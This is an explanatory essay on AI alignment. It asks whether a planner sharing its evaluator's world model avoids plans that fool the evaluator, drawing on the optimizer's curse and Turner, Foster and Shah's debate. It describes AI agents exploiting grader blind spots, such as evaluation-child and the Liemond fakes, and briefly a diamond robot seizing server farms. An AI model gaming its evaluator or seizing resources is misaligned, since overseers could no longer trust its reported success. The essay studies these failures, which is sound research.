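# Whether a planner that shares its evaluator's world model avoids plans that fool the evaluator

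## Planners, evaluators and the inputs that fool them

Many systems that choose what to do, artificial or human, divide the work between a planner, which proposes courses of action, and an evaluator, which scores them. Every evaluator makes some mistakes, so a plan can get a high score it doesn't deserve. This worries researchers in AI alignment, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, because a planner that searches hard for high scores may find such plans. Some researchers, including Alex Turner and Charles Foster, argue that the danger shrinks when one learned model does both jobs, because its proposals then stay close to the kinds of examples it learned from, which it judges well. Critics answer that a capable search is just as likely to find plans the evaluator wrongly scores highly, whether it runs inside or outside the system.

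### World model, planner and evaluator

Suppose a family is choosing a house to rent by the sea for a week in August. The planner comes up with houses to consider, which may come from memory, a friend or a booking site. For each house, the family then imagines how long the drive will take, how far away the beach will be and whether the children will sleep. The knowledge behind those forecasts is the family's world model. The evaluator judges how good the imagined week would be. In a family, the same people do all of this and don't notice that the steps are separate.

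In AI, a world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from a situation and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings and use them to try out actions before taking them. The paper also finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Surveys tend to define the term by function. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) applies it to any learned or partly learned system that predicts how the parts of an environment relevant to a task may change, given what has happened so far and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions.

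According to *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a policy, which turns observations and goals directly into actions, is a world model only if it also predicts outcomes. The paper also excludes reward models, value functions and critics, because they summarise how useful something is without modelling how the world changes. In terms of planners and evaluators, a policy is a planner that proposes actions by trained habit, while other planners use search or random draws. Reward models, value functions and critics are evaluators, as are the components other authors call graders or verifiers.

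### Adversarial inputs and blind spots

Suppose the family wants quiet, and judges it by the distance on the map to the nearest main road. The rule works in the villages they know. But one house on the booking site gets a top score under this rule because it is three kilometres from any main road, even though it is two hundred metres from the end of a runway.

That house is an adversarial input, which is a plan or other input that scores far higher than it deserves because it triggers an error in the evaluator. It lies in a blind spot, a region of inputs where the evaluator's scores are badly wrong. Here the blind spot includes every house whose noise comes from something other than traffic, such as an airfield, a quarry or a campsite with a disco. The familiar villages are on-distribution, meaning similar to the cases from which the family learned its rule. Blind spots can occur there too,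 but they are more likely in places unlike any the family has seen.

The word "adversarial" comes from research on image classifiers, where people deliberately alter a picture until the classifier confidently gives it the wrong label. But an input can be adversarial without hostile intent, as long as the evaluator makes an error and some process leads towards it. If the family sorts five thousand listings by distance from a main road, the house by the runway comes to the top of the list, even if its owner has never heard of the family's rule.

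### The optimizer's curse

Even an evaluator with no blind spots will tend to overrate the plan it scores highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that a decision maker who always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average, even when each estimate on its own is as likely to be too low as too high.

Suppose every house on the list is worth exactly 1,000 euros to the family. The family does not know this, and its estimates follow a bell curve around the true value, with independent errors and a standard deviation of 100 euros. If the family scores one house, its estimate is right on average. If it scores two and keeps the higher, it expects, on average, a week worth 1,056 euros and gets one worth 1,000. The table shows how the overestimate grows as the family scores more houses. The figures for up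 to ten houses are based on Smith and Winkler's, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The figures for more than ten are based on values that DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) computed in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* for the highest of n draws from a bell curve.

| Houses scored | Bits of selection | Expected overestimate of the winner (euros) |
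|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 56 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 154 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 225 |
| 500 | 9.0 | 304 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 385 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 486 |

Best-of-n means drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. The middle column shows a common measure of how strongly this search selects. Choosing the best of n applies about log2(n) bits of selection, so each doubling of the list adds one bit. The overestimate keeps growing as the list gets longer, but slowly. Going from one house to ten adds 154 euros, while going from ten thousand to a million adds only 101.

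The curse does not depend on the bell curve, as Ben-Haim's proof shows. In the proof, W is the option with the highest score and B is the option that is truly best. W's score is therefore at least as high as B's, while its true value is no higher than B's. So the gap, score minus true value, is at least as large for W as for B. Which option is B does not depend on the scores, so B's gap averages zero, and W's averages zero or more.

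The curse is weaker when the options differ more in true value. If three houses are all worth 1,000 euros, the expected overestimate is 85 euros. If they are worth 900, 1,000 and 1,100 euros, it falls to 54 euros, and the family picks the best house 73% of the time. If they are worth 800, 1,000 and 1,200 euros, it falls to 21 euros, and the family picks the best house 92% of the time. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007, after a fault in their simulation had made the curse look much milder.

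The winning option is also overestimated less when all the options share the same errors. Smith and Winkler give the case of two equally good options, each of which the evaluator rates either too high or too low by a fixed amount, say 100 euros, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good three times out of four, and the winner's average overestimate is 50 euros. If the errors always go the same way, the average is zero. A family that is too hopeful about the weather along the whole coast overrates every house equally, so its ranking doesn't change. However, an error shared by the planner and the evaluator can go unnoticed. For example, if the person who suggests the house by the runway and the person who judges it both ignore aircraft, neither will object to the house for that reason.

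*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the curse affects the estimate but need not make the decision worse. In the first example, all the houses are equally good, so the family loses nothing by taking the top-scoring one, though it expects too much from the house.

Blind spots change that because their errors are large. Suppose one house in a thousand stands by a runway, is worth nothing to the family, and still outscores every ordinary house. A family that looks at ten houses drawn at random has a 1% chance of booking a runway house. At a thousand houses the chance is 63%, and at ten thousand it is nearly 100%. The slow growth in the table also depends on the errors following a bell curve, under which huge errors almost never occur. If they instead follow a power law, under which very large errors are rare but do occur, the overestimate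 grows as a power of n. For one such law, a hundred times as many options make the overestimate about ten times as large.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as noisy evidence and combine it, by Bayes' rule, with a prior estimate of what such options are usually worth. This lowers high scores, and lowers them more when the noise is greater. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the adjustment requires knowing how uncertain the estimates are. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. A family that has never thought about aircraft has no reason to doubt its estimate for the house by the runway more than its estimate for any other house, so the remedy is least effective against the largest errors.

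### Three meanings of a shared world model

The phrase "the planner and the evaluator share a world model" can describe three quite different arrangements.

(a) Engineers build one network that supplies both the forecasts and the scores. The Shanghai team notes that a single internal model can produce pictures, descriptions of a state or proposed actions, depending on how one queries it. This removes some mismatches between the parts, but it doesn't determine where the proposals come from. The family, for example, can apply the same knowledge to three houses it remembers fondly or to the top of a sorted list of five thousand.

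(b) Proposals are samples from the model's learned distribution. Imagine a model that has learned from the records of a million family holidays and generates new ones with roughly the same frequencies. Few families book houses at the end of a runway, so the model rarely proposes one. The evaluator learned to score from the same records, which is a good but incomplete reason to expect accurate scores for the kinds of holiday the model proposes most often. If many families booked damp houses and described them as charming, the model will propose damp houses often and rate them well. A long enough run of samples will also include rare cases, as the arithmetic of one house in a thousand shows.

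(c) Proposals are freely optimised through the same model that scores them. Free optimisation means changing a proposal in whatever direction raises its score, with no requirement that it stay likely under the model. The family would slide a pin across the map, always away from the nearest main road, until it landed in the middle of a firing range. In AI the usual tool is the gradient, a calculation of which small change to a plan would raise its score fastest. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how such a planner, because it picks actions solely to improve the score, often proposes sequences unlike any in the model's training data.

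Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, explain why (b) and (c) ask different things of the same model. Write the score of a plan as its true value plus an error. To rank a handful of given plans correctly, the model needs errors that do not differ much from one plan to the next, and an error common to all of them cancels out. To improve a plan step by step, it also needs errors that do not change steeply as the plan changes, because

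slope of the score = slope of the true value + slope of the error.

As a planner raises a plan's score, the gain comes partly from improvements in the plan and partly from growing error in the evaluation. Once the plan's true value stops improving, any further gain comes only from error. The error can be small for every plan on the list and still change sharply with small changes to a plan. Wang and colleagues make a related point about learned simulators, which may rank policies well but be unsafe for optimising them.

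A planner that draws at random can still belong under (c) rather than (b). The cross-entropy method, a common planner for robots, draws many action sequences, keeps the few that score best, draws again around those, and repeats. It belongs under (c) because the search keeps reshaping the distribution it draws from to raise the score. Other designs fall between (b) and (c). For example, Liu and colleagues let their planner adjust a sampled plan but penalize it for moving away from the original.

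The argument for a shared model is most plausible for (b), where the proposals and the accurate scores both result from learning from the same data. Many of the counterexamples come from systems of type (c). The planner in those systems runs on the same model that scores its plans, so they show that (a) is not enough, but they do not refute (b). Likewise, good behaviour under sampling is weak evidence about how a system behaves once it has begun to optimise.

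### The claim in testable form

Put as a prediction, the claim is that the share of proposals that fall in blind spots stays small as search grows.

"Proposals" has to mean the plans that the search finally selects, because the danger lies in the selection. Under pure sampling, the share of blind-spot plans among all the draws stays the same however many there are, so counting all the draws would confirm the claim automatically.

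*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) calls a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed, and genuine if it succeeds. To measure a planner's adversarial rate, Tian, Wen and Li execute the plan it favours after every round of search and keep the problems that at least one of these plans solves. The rate is the fraction of those problems on which the final plan fails. This separates cases where the search found a working plan and then discarded it from cases where the problem was too hard. Testing plans by execution matters because the evaluator's own score is high for both adversarial and genuine plans.

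When nobody can carry out the plan, the test needs a substitute for execution, such as human judgment or a stronger evaluator that was not used in the search. The substitute may also have blind spots, and if they overlap with the first evaluator's, the test will undercount adversarial plans.

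## The argument as Alex Turner and Charles Foster made it

In late 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner published a series of essays against a common pattern in proposals for safe AI, in which an "actor" (a planner) proposes plans and a "grader" (an evaluator) scores them. Turner's *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) calls this pattern grader-optimization and rejects it outright, because an actor whose only goal is high scores has an incentive to look for adversarial inputs, plans that fool the grader. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this would hold even for a grader reasonably smarter than the actor.

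Turner expects a sufficiently clever actor to exploit a grader of plans whether the goal is to make diamonds, plant flowers or pet dogs. He reasons that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length and that some of them will fool the grader.

Turner's alternative is an agent that wants the diamonds themselves and has no separate wish for high scores. Charles Foster defended this alternative in the comments and made some of the clearest arguments for it. The argument involves a shared world model because Turner's agent uses one learned model both to think of plans and to predict their results, but neither he nor Foster started from that idea.

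### Two children

Turner's main illustration is a parable in which a mother wants her son, who has been goofing off at school, to take his education seriously. Suppose she can choose what he will care about. She could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well (Turner calls this boy "evaluation-child"), or about actually working hard and behaving well ("value-child").

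Each day evaluation-child thinks of some plans and uses a mental model of his mother to rate each one separately for hard work and good behaviour. He picks the plan with the highest total. Value-child predicts what each plan would lead to and drops the ones in which he doesn't work hard. Both boys study while their mother is still cleverer than they are.

Then evaluation-child gets to know his mother better. She has a crush on the gym teacher, and plans involving the gym teacher get slightly higher ratings than they should, so he spends a little less time working and more time near the gym. As he gets smarter, he works out her whole procedure for judging plans and finds that if he draws certain marks on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model of his mother returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

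Turner also describes value-child's first day at school with his new values. His friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about it in his maths class, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and starts walking away. He does this because of that prediction, not because he is trying to find a plan that he will rate highly.

Evaluation-child grades his plans by consulting a model of his mother, who never grades anything herself. That model is part of his own world model, so his planner and evaluator already share a world model, and he still fools the evaluator. The parable is therefore no evidence that sharing a world model is enough to prevent this. The two boys differ in what they are searching for.

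Turner does not think value-child is immune to mistakes. The commenter tailcalled imagined value-child reading some popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would cure his distraction, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen and that value-child would be overrating a plan. He claimed only that value-child does not go looking for such errors. Turner also allowed that one value can mislead another in the same agent. For example, a taste for luxury might propose buying a golden laptop and emphasize that the purchase will stimulate the economy, so that the wish to help others supports it too. He expected a sufficiently intelligent agent to settle such conflicts by bargaining among its values.

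### A diamond-seeking agent in code

Turner sketched an agent of the value-child type in pseudocode, with the warning that the sketch leaves a lot out. The agent has a learned world model and a "diamond shard", a circuit that scores a predicted future by its diamonds. A shard, in Turner's usage, is any learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. According to the code and its comments, planning is meant to go like this:

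1. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. The world model predicts what would follow, and the diamond shard scores the prediction.
2. The world model samples five modifications of the current plan.
3. The world model predicts the consequences of each modified plan in turn, and the diamond shard scores them.
4. The agent adopts the first modification that beats the current plan's score, and then samples five more.
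5. When no sampled modification is an improvement, the agent carries out the plan.

The printed code, apparently by mistake, passes the old plan to the world model again when it should predict the consequences of the modified plan. If the world model gives the same prediction each time, the new score can never beat the current one, and the agent keeps its plan to do nothing. The code also makes a smaller mistake after it finds an improvement. It moves on to the next of the five modifications, although it should generate new ones according to the comment beside it.

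In the intended version, one model both proposes plans and predicts their outcomes, and the diamond shard supplies the preference. Sampling makes any single change unlikely to be very strange, and taking the first improvement instead of the best of five keeps the selection at each step weak. But selection accumulates over many steps. Choosing one modification out of five applies at most about 2.3 bits of selection, so a hundred rounds could apply up to 230 bits, while choosing the best of a million finished plans applies only about 20. Even if each change is likely given the plan before it, the final plan may be unlike anything in the agent's experience. If the loop runs for long enough, it can come close to free optimisation.

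Carrying out a plan can also involve starting another search. Turner's example is a plan to research better ways of making diamonds, and that research might use a different search method. The agent therefore also chooses its search method by predicting how many diamonds will result.

### The premises

Turner's essays and the discussion below them contain a statistical argument about where proposals come from and a reflective argument about which searches an agent would choose to run if it understood its own errors. Turner and Foster did not number their premises, so the lists below are a reconstruction.

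The statistical strand:

1. The planner draws its proposals from a model that learned from experience, and plans that worked had more influence on what it learned.
2. Most proposals therefore resemble plans whose results the model has already learned about.
3. The evaluator learned from the same experience, so it scores such plans accurately.
4. A better generator produces good plans more often, so the planner needs fewer samples and selects less strongly for errors.
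5. The plan that the planner finally chooses therefore seldom lies in a blind spot.

The reflective strand:

1. An agent that makes plans also decides how to make them, including what to consider next and when to stop.
2. Such an agent can predict that some ways of searching will turn up plans that fool it.
3. It judges a way of searching by the results it expects in the world, and ignores how high a score the search will report.
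4. It therefore has reason to avoid the ways of searching that would fool it.

For the statistical strand, Turner relied partly on introspection. He said that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the work goes into thinking of them. If he is choosing among three research projects and is grumpy while considering one, he may pass over the best project, but he doesn't expect a disaster. He also pointed out that, besides rating plans differently, a businessman and an animal-welfare activist think of different plans because each has spent years learning about different things.

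A better generator can reduce how many holiday houses the family has to consider. If one listing in five hundred suits them, they will need to look at about five hundred. If a friend who knows their taste suggests houses, and one in ten suits them, they will need to look at about ten. The selection required falls from 9 bits to 3.3. If one house in a thousand is by a runway, among both the listings and the friend's suggestions, the chance of coming across at least one falls from 39% to 1%.

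Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote many of the critical comments on *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, replied that considering only two or three plans doesn't alone make anything safer. Those plans are presumably not random, so one has to ask what produced them. He granted that an AI restricted to plans much like ones that people or AIs have already tried would be meaningfully safer in the medium term, but said that people will eventually want very novel plans, and the original problem will then return.

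Another weak point is that "worked" in the first premise is ambiguous. It could mean that a plan succeeded when someone tried it, in which case the generator learns from real outcomes. But it could also mean that the evaluator gave the plan a high score. The generator would then learn to repeat the evaluator's mistakes, and its most typical proposals may lie in the evaluator's blind spots.

### What each strand requires

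The statistical strand of the argument depends on shared experience more than on a shared network. It could hold for two separate networks, one proposing plans and one scoring them, if both learned from the same records, but it fails even for a single network doing both jobs if the planner optimises freely instead of sampling. Shah considered this change to Turner's pseudocode, replacing the sampler with a search for the highest-scoring input. He agreed that the agent would then be more likely to find an adversarial input, and attributed this to the change in which plans the planner considers. The world model and the diamond shard would stay the same.

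Foster made the same distinction between sampling and searching for the top score, using image generators as an example. He called the two very different pieces of code with very different outputs. The statistical part of the argument does not require self-knowledge. For example, a program that generates holiday plans can benefit from staying close to its training data without representing itself.

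The reflective strand does require self-knowledge. A family that knows its rule about main roads is crude can decide not to sort five thousand listings by it, no matter who compiled them. They only need to suspect that the rule fails somewhere and that sorting a long list will bring the failures to the top, even if they can't predict that the problem will be aircraft. Sharing a world model between the planner and the evaluator matters less here than having a world model that covers the agent's own thinking.

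Sharing a model has the separate advantage of giving the evaluator more information. Shah's example is a plan to synthesise a DNA sequence and release it in a pond. Someone who reads only the finished plan will struggle to tell what the sequence is for. If the planner and the evaluator use the same model, the evaluator also has access to whatever led to the sequence when it scores the plan. Shah accepted this point, but added that designers could show a separate evaluator all the reasoning behind a plan, or even the planner's entire training history.

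### Scoring the search before running it

Foster illustrated the reflective part of the argument by imagining a programmer who interrupts an agent during an exhaustive search and looks at which functions it is running. The agent is going through every possible plan and predicting what would happen if it carried that plan out, but no function predicts what would happen if it generated plans this way. Foster argued that if the agent made this second kind of prediction, it would conclude that scoring every plan and taking the winner produces a plan that fools the grader, and it would drop the method.

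In a comment on *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Vivek Hebbar expressed the idea using U, the agent's ideal standard, and Eval, the score from its imperfect evaluator. When the evaluator scores the plan "search widely and take whatever gets the highest Eval", it can infer from information about its own workings that some plans have a very high Eval and a very low U, and that a wide search will tend to find them. It therefore gives the plan a low score, and the agent doesn't carry it out. Hebbar's version also explains why an agent would try to improve its evaluator, since the agent would accept a replacement that it expected to track U more closely.

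The holiday houses again allow a calculation. Suppose this time that ordinary houses really do differ in value, along a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 euros and a standard deviation of 100, and that the family judges them perfectly. As before, one house in a thousand is a worthless runway house that outscores the rest. If the family takes the top-scoring house out of n, the expected value of what it gets is

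0.999ⁿ × (expected value of the best of n ordinary houses).

The first factor is the chance that none of the houses is a runway house. The result is 1,142 euros for ten houses, 1,165 euros for fifty, about 790 euros for five hundred, and about six cents for ten thousand. A family that knows these figures will stop after looking at a few dozen houses.

A family that has never thought of runways leaves out the first factor. It expects 1,304 euros from five hundred houses and 1,385 from ten thousand, so it goes through the whole list. The reflective strand therefore protects an agent only to the extent that it has a fair idea of how common and how bad its blind spots are. Smith and Winkler's remedy has the same weakness, because an agent that underestimates its errors on plans will probably also misjudge the searches that turn up those errors. Wei Dai, another commenter, saw the sects and ideologies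 that people invent as a sign that even reflective agents often run into dangerous ideas.

Hebbar's version also raises the question of what U is. One commenter objected that he couldn't specify his own ideal standard, so he couldn't say what approximating it would mean. Another suggested comparing foresight with hindsight, which requires no ideal. If someone persuades you that you will like coffee, and you try it and find it disgusting, your earlier judgment was wrong by the standard of your later one. Turner also saw no need for an ideal standard. In his view, a person's values are many learned influences on decisions, with no further function behind them that they approximate.

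### Objections to the framing

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thought that Turner's real target was a simple grader that never learns. It judges a plan only by its consequences, so it can't mark a plan down for seeming sketchy, and it faces an enormous range of unusual plans. A grader that compared each plan with a billion stored patterns could lose some of them and work about as well as before. Some graders would then also have the robustness to small defects that Turner had presented as an advantage of values.

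Byrnes also separated two claims that he thought the essays conflated. The first is that one part of an agent lists plans and another part grades them, which Byrnes considers almost a tautology for people, since they do what they feel motivated to do. The second is that the agent's world model includes its own grader, and that the agent most prefers plans that make this grader give a high score. This describes a hedonist, who plans to have pleasant feelings about his own thoughts.

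Turner replied that he had kept expecting to find a disagreement and hadn't really found one. On 26 December 2022 he clarified in his essays that by grader-optimization he meant an actor optimising mainly or only for the grader's output. If he thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is using a grader, which is fine. It would be grader-optimization if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. He could then happily accept a plan that tricked him into expecting fun and delivered none.

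The clarification answers Byrnes, but it narrows the argument to what an agent is trying to do, and the optimizer's curse doesn't depend on that. If Turner compared ten thousand ways to spend the day and chose the one he rated highest, he would overrate it by about as much whether he cared about fun or about his ratings of fun. Caring about fun would help only if it led him to search less or to distrust the winner, as it should according to the reflective strand of the argument.

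Shah doubted the distinction. He said that the only reason to sample modifications in Turner's pseudocode seems to be to find ones that the diamond shard scores highly, and he asked why that isn't grader-optimization. Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory definition and had relied on examples, then pointed to the agents' histories. An agent that was rewarded for raising a grader's output will have learned a lot about the grader, so "study how the grader works" will be a natural proposal for it. An agent that was rewarded for getting diamonds will mostly have ideas about diamonds. This is a better answer, but it makes the safety of the plans depend on what the generator learned from, which belongs to the statistical strand. Shah replied that in that case Turner should be comparing the histories, which Turner had left out of his essays.

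Shah also disputed Turner's complaint that an actor tries to fool its grader while the grader tries not to be fooled. Shah argued that, once the designers count as part of the system, an agent with values of its own has the same conflict with the people who trained it. For example, the mother may aim for value-child but get "almost-value-child", who values challenging things that require hard work. He enrols in harder and harder courses, and his grades get worse and worse. His plan scores high on the value his mother instilled but low on the one she meant to instil. Byrnes made a similar point, saying that Turner's framework only moves the conflict out of view.

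Turner answered that values don't have to be exact. A person's love of sweets consists of thousands of small habits, and someone who stopped salivating at the word "candy" would still love sweets. Shah agreed that losing one habit does little harm, but he worried that training might reward the wrong thing and so instil the wrong value, which would direct the agent's search as forcefully as the right one.

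Turner asked whether the agent overrates plans relative to its own values, while Shah asked whether it overrates them relative to what its designers wanted. A shared world model might reduce errors of Turner's kind, but it doesn't bring the agent's values closer to the designers' intentions. The result of any test that involves carrying out plans to see whether they succeed also depends on which standard is used, since almost-value-child's plans succeed at what he is trying to do.

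Foster and Shah then debated which design is easier to get right. Foster said that grader-optimization needs both an actor that pursues the grader's scores and a grader that the actor can't exploit, while the alternative needs only an agent that pursues diamonds. Shah replied that the alternative needs a robust grader too, because to instil the right value, the trainers have to judge the agent's plans accurately, or they will reward the wrong ones. If they can judge plans that well, they already have a robust grader. Turner took the opposite view in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* (2022), arguing that robust grading is unnecessary and that it is easy to describe plausible courses of training that do without it.

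Foster suggested that trainers could look at the reasons behind an agent's decisions and reward the right reasons, even when the plans themselves are too complicated to judge. Shah was willing to count this as accurate evaluation. Foster conceded that agents with their own values were not obviously better, though he still found them more promising. Shah said that, if forced to choose, he would pick grader-optimizers, mainly because people don't yet know what they want an AI to value.

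## A dispute over look-alike diamonds and an agent's own search

In February 2023 a LessWrong user asked whether the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust, meaning that they hold even for inputs chosen to break them. The discussion that followed, mainly between Charles Foster and a commenter called DaemonicSigil, was about an agent that nobody is trying to fool. The critics claim that such an agent still needs a robust evaluator, because its own search for good plans puts the same pressure on the evaluator as an outside adversary would.

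### Liemonds

Suppose trainers want an agent to make diamonds, but training leaves it with an evaluator that scores certain cheap fakes, called "Liemonds", as highly as real diamonds.

Careful trainers would try to prevent this. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner imagines a robot that has already learned about the world from a large body of data and from human demonstrations. Its trainers reward it for approaching diamonds, then swap in other things, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object that isn't a diamond, and penalise it for approaching those. Turner expects the robot to end up acting on its existing concept of a diamond, because few of its other concepts would separate the rewarded cases from the penalised ones. A Liemond is a fake that gets past this training, perhaps because the trainers didn't think to include it.

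The argument that the agent will then make Liemonds has four steps:

1. The planner looks for whatever the evaluator scores highly.
2. Liemonds are cheaper than diamonds and score as well, so a plan to make Liemonds scores higher than a plan to make diamonds with the same resources.
3. The planner can think of the cheaper plan, because it reasons generally. An agent that can think of earning money with a printing shop can also think of printing the money.
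4. From the agent's point of view nothing has gone wrong, so reflection doesn't stop it.

Suppose a diamond costs 100 euros to make and a Liemond costs 10. With 1,000 euros, the agent can make ten diamonds, for a score of 10, or a hundred Liemonds, for a score of 100 if the evaluator is completely fooled. An evaluator that is only partly fooled can still score the Liemonds higher. If it gives each one a fifth of a diamond's score, they total 20. The Liemonds score lower than the diamonds only if each gets less than a tenth of a diamond's score, and a cheaper fake would have to be marked down further.

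One difference between the planner and an outside saboteur is that the saboteur tries to make the evaluator wrong, while the planner seeks a high score whether or not it is deserved. If Liemonds cost 200 euros each, a saboteur might still put them in front of the agent, but the planner would not choose them. The agent's own search therefore exploits only errors that make a high score easier to get than it would be with the real thing. This gives some protection, but not much if there are many kinds of fake, since the planner needs only one that is easier to get.

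### Foster's answers

Foster first answers that the agent searches for diamonds, not high scores. This is Turner's distinction between the two children again, and it gives the agent a reason not to tamper with its own evaluator. But an agent can make Liemonds without caring about scores. If its notion of a diamond includes Liemonds, it can arrive at them by looking for an efficient way to make what it regards as diamonds.

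His second answer is that an agent rewarded in training for finding and making real diamonds will have many habits of thought about doing so, and none about forgery, because training never reinforced any. This makes a Liemond plan less likely to come up, but Turner's own story shows how a general planner can go beyond its habits. His imagined robot eventually takes over server farms around the world, and he explains that training need never have rewarded it for anything like that. The robot pursues diamonds using general planning machinery that can adapt a plan to a new situation, and the same machinery could come up with forgery.

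It is also unclear what training reinforces when it rewards the agent for reaching a diamond. One commenter on Turner's story pointed out that an update strengthens everything in the network that contributed to the rewarded action. The commenter suspected that very large networks generalise well because they promote all the hypotheses that fit the data instead of only one. If so, a circuit that responds only to real diamonds and one that responds equally to real diamonds and Liemonds could both grow stronger as long as no Liemond appears in training.

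Foster's third answer is that the agent's queries to the world will return information about diamonds. If it asks where diamonds come from, for example, it will learn about mines and industrial presses. Such answers will lead the planner towards diamonds if its world model distinguishes them from Liemonds and it asks about diamonds, but if it in effect asks what would satisfy the evaluator, the answers will include Liemonds. Even an agent that asks about diamonds will come across imitations if it reads enough.

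The second and third answers make the agent less likely to think of Liemonds, but once it has thought of them, it is just as likely to choose them. Suppose one proposal in ten thousand involves Liemonds and the agent considers three proposals for each decision. The chance that it has thought of them at least once is 26% after a thousand decisions and 95% after ten thousand. If it remembers what it finds, it can keep choosing Liemonds after finding them once, because the plan will keep looking better than the alternatives.

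### Four ways to build the agent

Whether the agent's evaluator has to be robust also depends on how the agent turns scores into actions. The exchange compared four designs.

| Design | How it arrives at a plan | What makes it choose Liemonds |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search over a value network | Looks ahead through possible actions and scores where they lead | A high score from the network |
| Sampling in proportion to exp(U/T) | Draws a whole course of events at random, favouring high scores | A high score, more strongly at low temperature |
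| Actor trained by a critic's gradients | Acts on habits that the critic's scores have shaped | A critic whose scores rise in the direction of fakes |
| Plain policy gradient | Acts on habits that past rewards have shaped | Rewards for fakes, or a planner that it has learned internally |

Both sides' reasoning implies that the first two designs need a robust evaluator. Foster's defence is that the agent doesn't search for high scores, so the defence doesn't cover a tree search over a value network, which does search for them. Go programs search this way, though they also use a policy prior (a learned estimate of which moves are plausible) to decide where to look first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that poor value estimates can mislead such a search even when the prior is reasonable.

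In the second design, U is the score of a course of events, and T, the temperature, controls how much the score matters. With the numbers above, a course of events with a hundred Liemonds is exp(90/T) times as likely as one with ten diamonds, or about 8,100 times as likely at a temperature of 10. Raising the temperature weakens the preference for Liemonds, but also the preference for diamonds over nothing. At a temperature of 1,000, the agent is only 1% more likely to produce a given course of events with ten diamonds than one with none.

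The formula has no term for how likely a course of events is under the agent's learned distribution, so the design counts as free optimisation even though it samples. Suppose we add such a term, and the learned distribution makes the Liemond plan a million times less likely than the diamond plan. The agent then prefers diamonds by about 120 to 1 at a temperature of 10, but at a temperature of 5, where the score has more influence, it prefers Liemonds by about 66 to 1. Staying close to past experience therefore protects this agent from Liemonds only if the score's influence is modest.

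Foster's answers work best for the plain policy-gradient agent. Policy-gradient training makes an action more likely when the agent takes it and receives a high reward, and it doesn't require an evaluator that scores imagined plans. If the agent never makes a Liemond in training, it is never rewarded for making one, and if it makes one by accident, trainers who can spot the fake will discourage it from making more.

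Such an agent may still acquire an evaluator. Turner trains his diamond-seeking robot by policy gradient, and he expects it to learn to plan during this training if it hasn't already done so from its earlier data. Once it compares imagined plans by how many diamonds it expects from them, the Liemond argument applies to that comparison. Whether the argument applies to a capable agent therefore depends on the procedure the agent has learned, even if it was trained by policy gradient.

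### What an actor learns from its critic

Actor-critic systems, the remaining design, are harder to classify. The actor is a planner that proposes actions, and the critic is an evaluator that estimates how much reward will follow. The actor doesn't search for the highest-scoring action when it makes a decision, but training uses the critic's gradient to adjust the actor so that its actions score higher. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore describes the actor as approximating the choice of the action that the critic rates highest.

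Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that an actor trained in this way tends to end up with actions that the critic overrates. Their proof compares two small updates to the same actor. One follows the critic's gradient and produces actor A. The other follows the gradient of the true value, which nobody knows in practice, and produces actor B. If the steps are small enough,

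critic's score for A ≥ critic's score for B,

true value of B ≥ true value of A.

If the critic doesn't underrate B on average, its score for B is at least B's true value. Together, the inequalities imply that the critic's score for A is at least A's true value. The critic can therefore be right about B and still overrate A, the actor that training produces.

To see whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained a standard actor-critic system on two simulated walking tasks for a million steps. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the rewards the actor collected over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were clearly too high. The paper also describes a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action, the actor adopts it, and the next update reinforces it.

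So an actor can learn its critic's errors, which supports DaemonicSigil's side for this design. It also weakens the reply that the agent's habits were never reinforced towards fakes, because an actor can move towards an action that has never earned a reward. Suppose the diamond-making actor decides how much of its 1,000 euros to spend on Liemonds, and each extra 100 euros raises the critic's score by 9 but results in one fewer diamond. If the critic extrapolates this way, its gradient points towards Liemonds before the agent has made any.

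This has limits. A gradient reflects only small changes, so the actor won't jump to a distant blind spot if every path to it first lowers the score. The actor also tries its actions during training, and rewards that fall short of the critic's estimates can correct the critic. In the walking tasks, these corrections weren't enough to remove the overestimation. They would help even less with Liemonds if the trainers couldn't recognise a fake, because the rewards wouldn't fall short.

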